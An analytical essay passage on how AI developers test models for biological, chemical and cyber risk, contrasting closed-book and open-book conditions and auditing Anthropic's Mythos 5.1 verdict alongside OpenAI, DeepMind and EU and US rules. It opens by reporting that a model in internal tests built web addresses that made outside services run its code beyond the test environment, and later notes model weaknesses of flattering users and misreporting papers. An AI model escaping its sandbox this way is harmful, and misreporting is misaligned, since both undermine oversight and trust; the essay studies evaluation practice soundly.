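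The model could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in its conversation, for example in search results. Anthropic added this restriction after finding in internal tests that a model could construct web addresses that made external services run the model's code outside the test environment. So a company can offer search while closing at least one route to misuse. If it can do this for a public exam, it could do the same for the Virology Capabilities Test.

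Two of the biology tests come close to a proper comparison. In the virus-shell test, the model predicts which of 1,000 unpublished protein variants will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran it in five conditions, each with the same time and computing budget. In the first, the model had no protein model or protein data. In the second, it could use ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. In the other three, it received different collections of public sequences and trained its own model.

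Mythos 5.1 beat the reference score with no added material, so the test's main result did not depend on references, but the ranking of models did. Mythos 5.1 was the best model with nothing to consult, while Opus 5 did slightly better when the collection included sequences from the same family of viruses. Those sequences belonged to a different variety of the virus, and Anthropic calls the data "potentially misleading". A closed-book test cannot measure how well a model uses such material.

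In one condition of the RNA test, the model had to design sequences from a small set of measurements. In another, it could also read eight reports from earlier attempts, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports. But Anthropic also raised the limit on tool use from two hours to 24 and doubled the amount of text the model could process, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the reports.

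### An audit of one verdict

The claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is the one most worth checking, because later verdicts build on it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks afterwards, Anthropic reasons that the newer model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2.

To cross the CB-2 threshold, a model would have to substitute for one of a few world-leading specialists while a well-resourced team completed all the work from design to dissemination. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet this threshold but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

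The two automated tests aimed at CB-2 covered RNA design and the virus shell. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's first threshold for notable capability on both, so withholding references can't explain the reassuring verdict here. Anthropic regards the tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of danger, and reached its verdict despite these scores.

The evidence for the verdict comes from the exercises with people, which were open-book. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might give. The scale therefore compares the model's help with what is available online, but the comparison relies on the expert's judgement rather than a control group. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the help saves an expert meaningful time.

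Anthropic names four disqualifying weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas and tended to settle on the same design regardless of the prompt. It accepted users' framing and reassured them about obstacles until they challenged it. It sometimes misreported what papers had found. It also wrote protocols with the wrong level of detail and presented guesses as firm estimates.

A search engine would not obviously fix any of these problems. The model had one and still misread the literature. It could presumably have looked up some of the quantities it guessed, but evidently did not do so reliably. According to Anthropic, better prompts and agent software reduced the problems somewhat, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

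The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant pathologist and three had a general microbiologist. The graders could not reliably tell the patholog teams' submissions from the microbiologist teams', and the best microbiologist team beat one pathologist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

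Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, but points out that the specialists still spotted technical problems that the model missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. The result suggests that the model can replace a more common sort of expert, such as an ordinary plant pathologist, but does not show that it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists. The exercise also gives no estimate of uplift, because no team worked without the model.

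The evidence on chemistry is more limited. All the automated tests in the chemical and biological portfolio concern biology, so only the expert ratings cover chemistry. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, but may have asked different questions or used the model less well. A developer who wants to rule out novel chemical weapons needs more evidence than this, and chemistry is where Danzig thought a trained person could follow a recipe.

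Other conditions could have made the model look weaker than it is. The version without safeguards seemed to show the weaknesses more strongly than the final one, which Anthropic says modestly lowers its confidence. A well-resourced team would also have subscriptions, private data, specialist software and months to work. Anthropic's main answer is that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. Evaluators face this difficulty as well as attackers, so they may underestimate what the model can do.

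An open-book test can also understate ability if its tools are clumsy, and there is some sign of this in the tests of the newer Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that the expert teams had "significant operational issues" with particular products and tools, which were not necessarily the model's fault. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

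The verdict looks reasonable for biology, and access to references is unlikely to overturn it. The uncertainty comes from how few people took part, how hard they pushed the model, and where the threshold is. A rating of 4 sounds much like CB-2, but Anthropic does not say whether a single 4 would have changed the verdict.

For hacking, a lack of reference material could matter more. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two tiers, partly because it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". The upper tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The four cyber tests mostly concern single programs. A model might need manuals, research papers and old exploits to develop a new attack, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Mythos 5.1 had them.

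### Decisions without proof of inability

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous without proof. In 2025, for example, it gave ChatGPT agent its high biological and chemical rating without "definitive evidence" that the threshold applied. The product came with a visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to users' files in services such as Google Drive. A closed-book test of the underlying model would not have measured the product customers were using, because it would have left out these tools.

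In 2026 the company did the same for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. By the September launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold, which it defines by what the model can do "with the right tools and access". This is in effect an open-book standard, so a later model's failure to find flaws without tools would not show that it was below the threshold.

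This kind of caution can block harmless work, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own cyber filters still block some. But it means the developer doesn't have to infer from a low score that the model lacks a capability.

Google DeepMind has changed its thresholds while its models improved. It published version 3.0 of its safety framework in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published between the two, describes the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain as one of "information risks". If information is the danger, it matters a great deal whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. The *Frontier Safety Framework* now sets separate misuse levels for those weapons and for hacking. Anyone who cites the Gemini 3 Pro results as evidence about Gemini 4 would be relying on an older model and an older framework.

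### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, has the strictest wording on tools. Companies that sign it commit, in an appendix to the safety and security chapter, to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could realistically manage. They also commit to match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including comparable agent software and access to tools.

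On a plain reading, the Code rules out using a model's failure on a closed-book test as the main evidence about a product that can browse the web. It does not list the references a test must include, so developers still have to decide what is realistic and defend their choice.

The Code, which companies sign voluntarily, helps them comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but doesn't address access to search engines or documents during tests. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also binding, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and leaves test conditions largely to them. Anthropic says it uses a single compliance framework for both laws.

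METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sketches a framework for a hypothetical developer. It has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, suitable tests and rigorous testing. The division is useful because a team can run an unsuitable test rigorously. For example, perfect statistics don't make a closed-book quiz suitable if attackers can look things up.

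American guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in January 2025. It advises developers to start by considering plausible attackers and what they could do with a model. A later NIST draft on automated benchmarks covers how to choose tests that suit their purpose and how to report the way evaluators ran them. Neither draft requires anyone to give a model web access. CAISI's compromise in its own cyber tests, which is to allow approved websites and package downloads, is more concrete than either draft.

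STREAM is a voluntary 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers what developers disclose, including how they elicited the model's abilities, how human comparison groups performed, and how the results led to the conclusion. A developer could follow it and still run a closed-book test, but readers would know the test was closed-book and could discount the result.

### Gaps in the published record

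The Mythos 5.1 system card describes test conditions unevenly. Anthropic describes the virus-shell test well enough for an outsider to see exactly what the model had access to. For the Virology Capabilities Test, it gives the experts' average and refers readers to earlier system cards for the details. For RNA design, it says the specialists had two to three hours but not whether they could search the web. A reader can't tell whether the model and the people worked under the same conditions.

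A developer could supply the missing details by adding one line to each result, listing the model's tools, the documents in its prompt and any websites it could reach, with a matching line for the human group. These details would not help an attacker. Paired scores would take more work, but the Chartography results suggest that they can completely change a conclusion.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic publishes its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions, and detailed transcripts of weapons work would be dangerous to release. Outsiders could inspect such material in confidence. Under the EU Code, companies send their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which may therefore know more about test conditions than the public does.

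Developers also revise what they have published. OpenAI (2026) amended the GPT-6 Astra card twice in September, once to add results from updated versions of some alignment tests, and kept a dated list of the changes. Other developers would do well to keep such a list, because without one, two people can cite the same card for different numbers.

Test conditions are least well documented for open-weight models, where they matter most and should be easiest to find. The coverage of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score did not make clear the conditions under which the model was tested, and its weights are now public.
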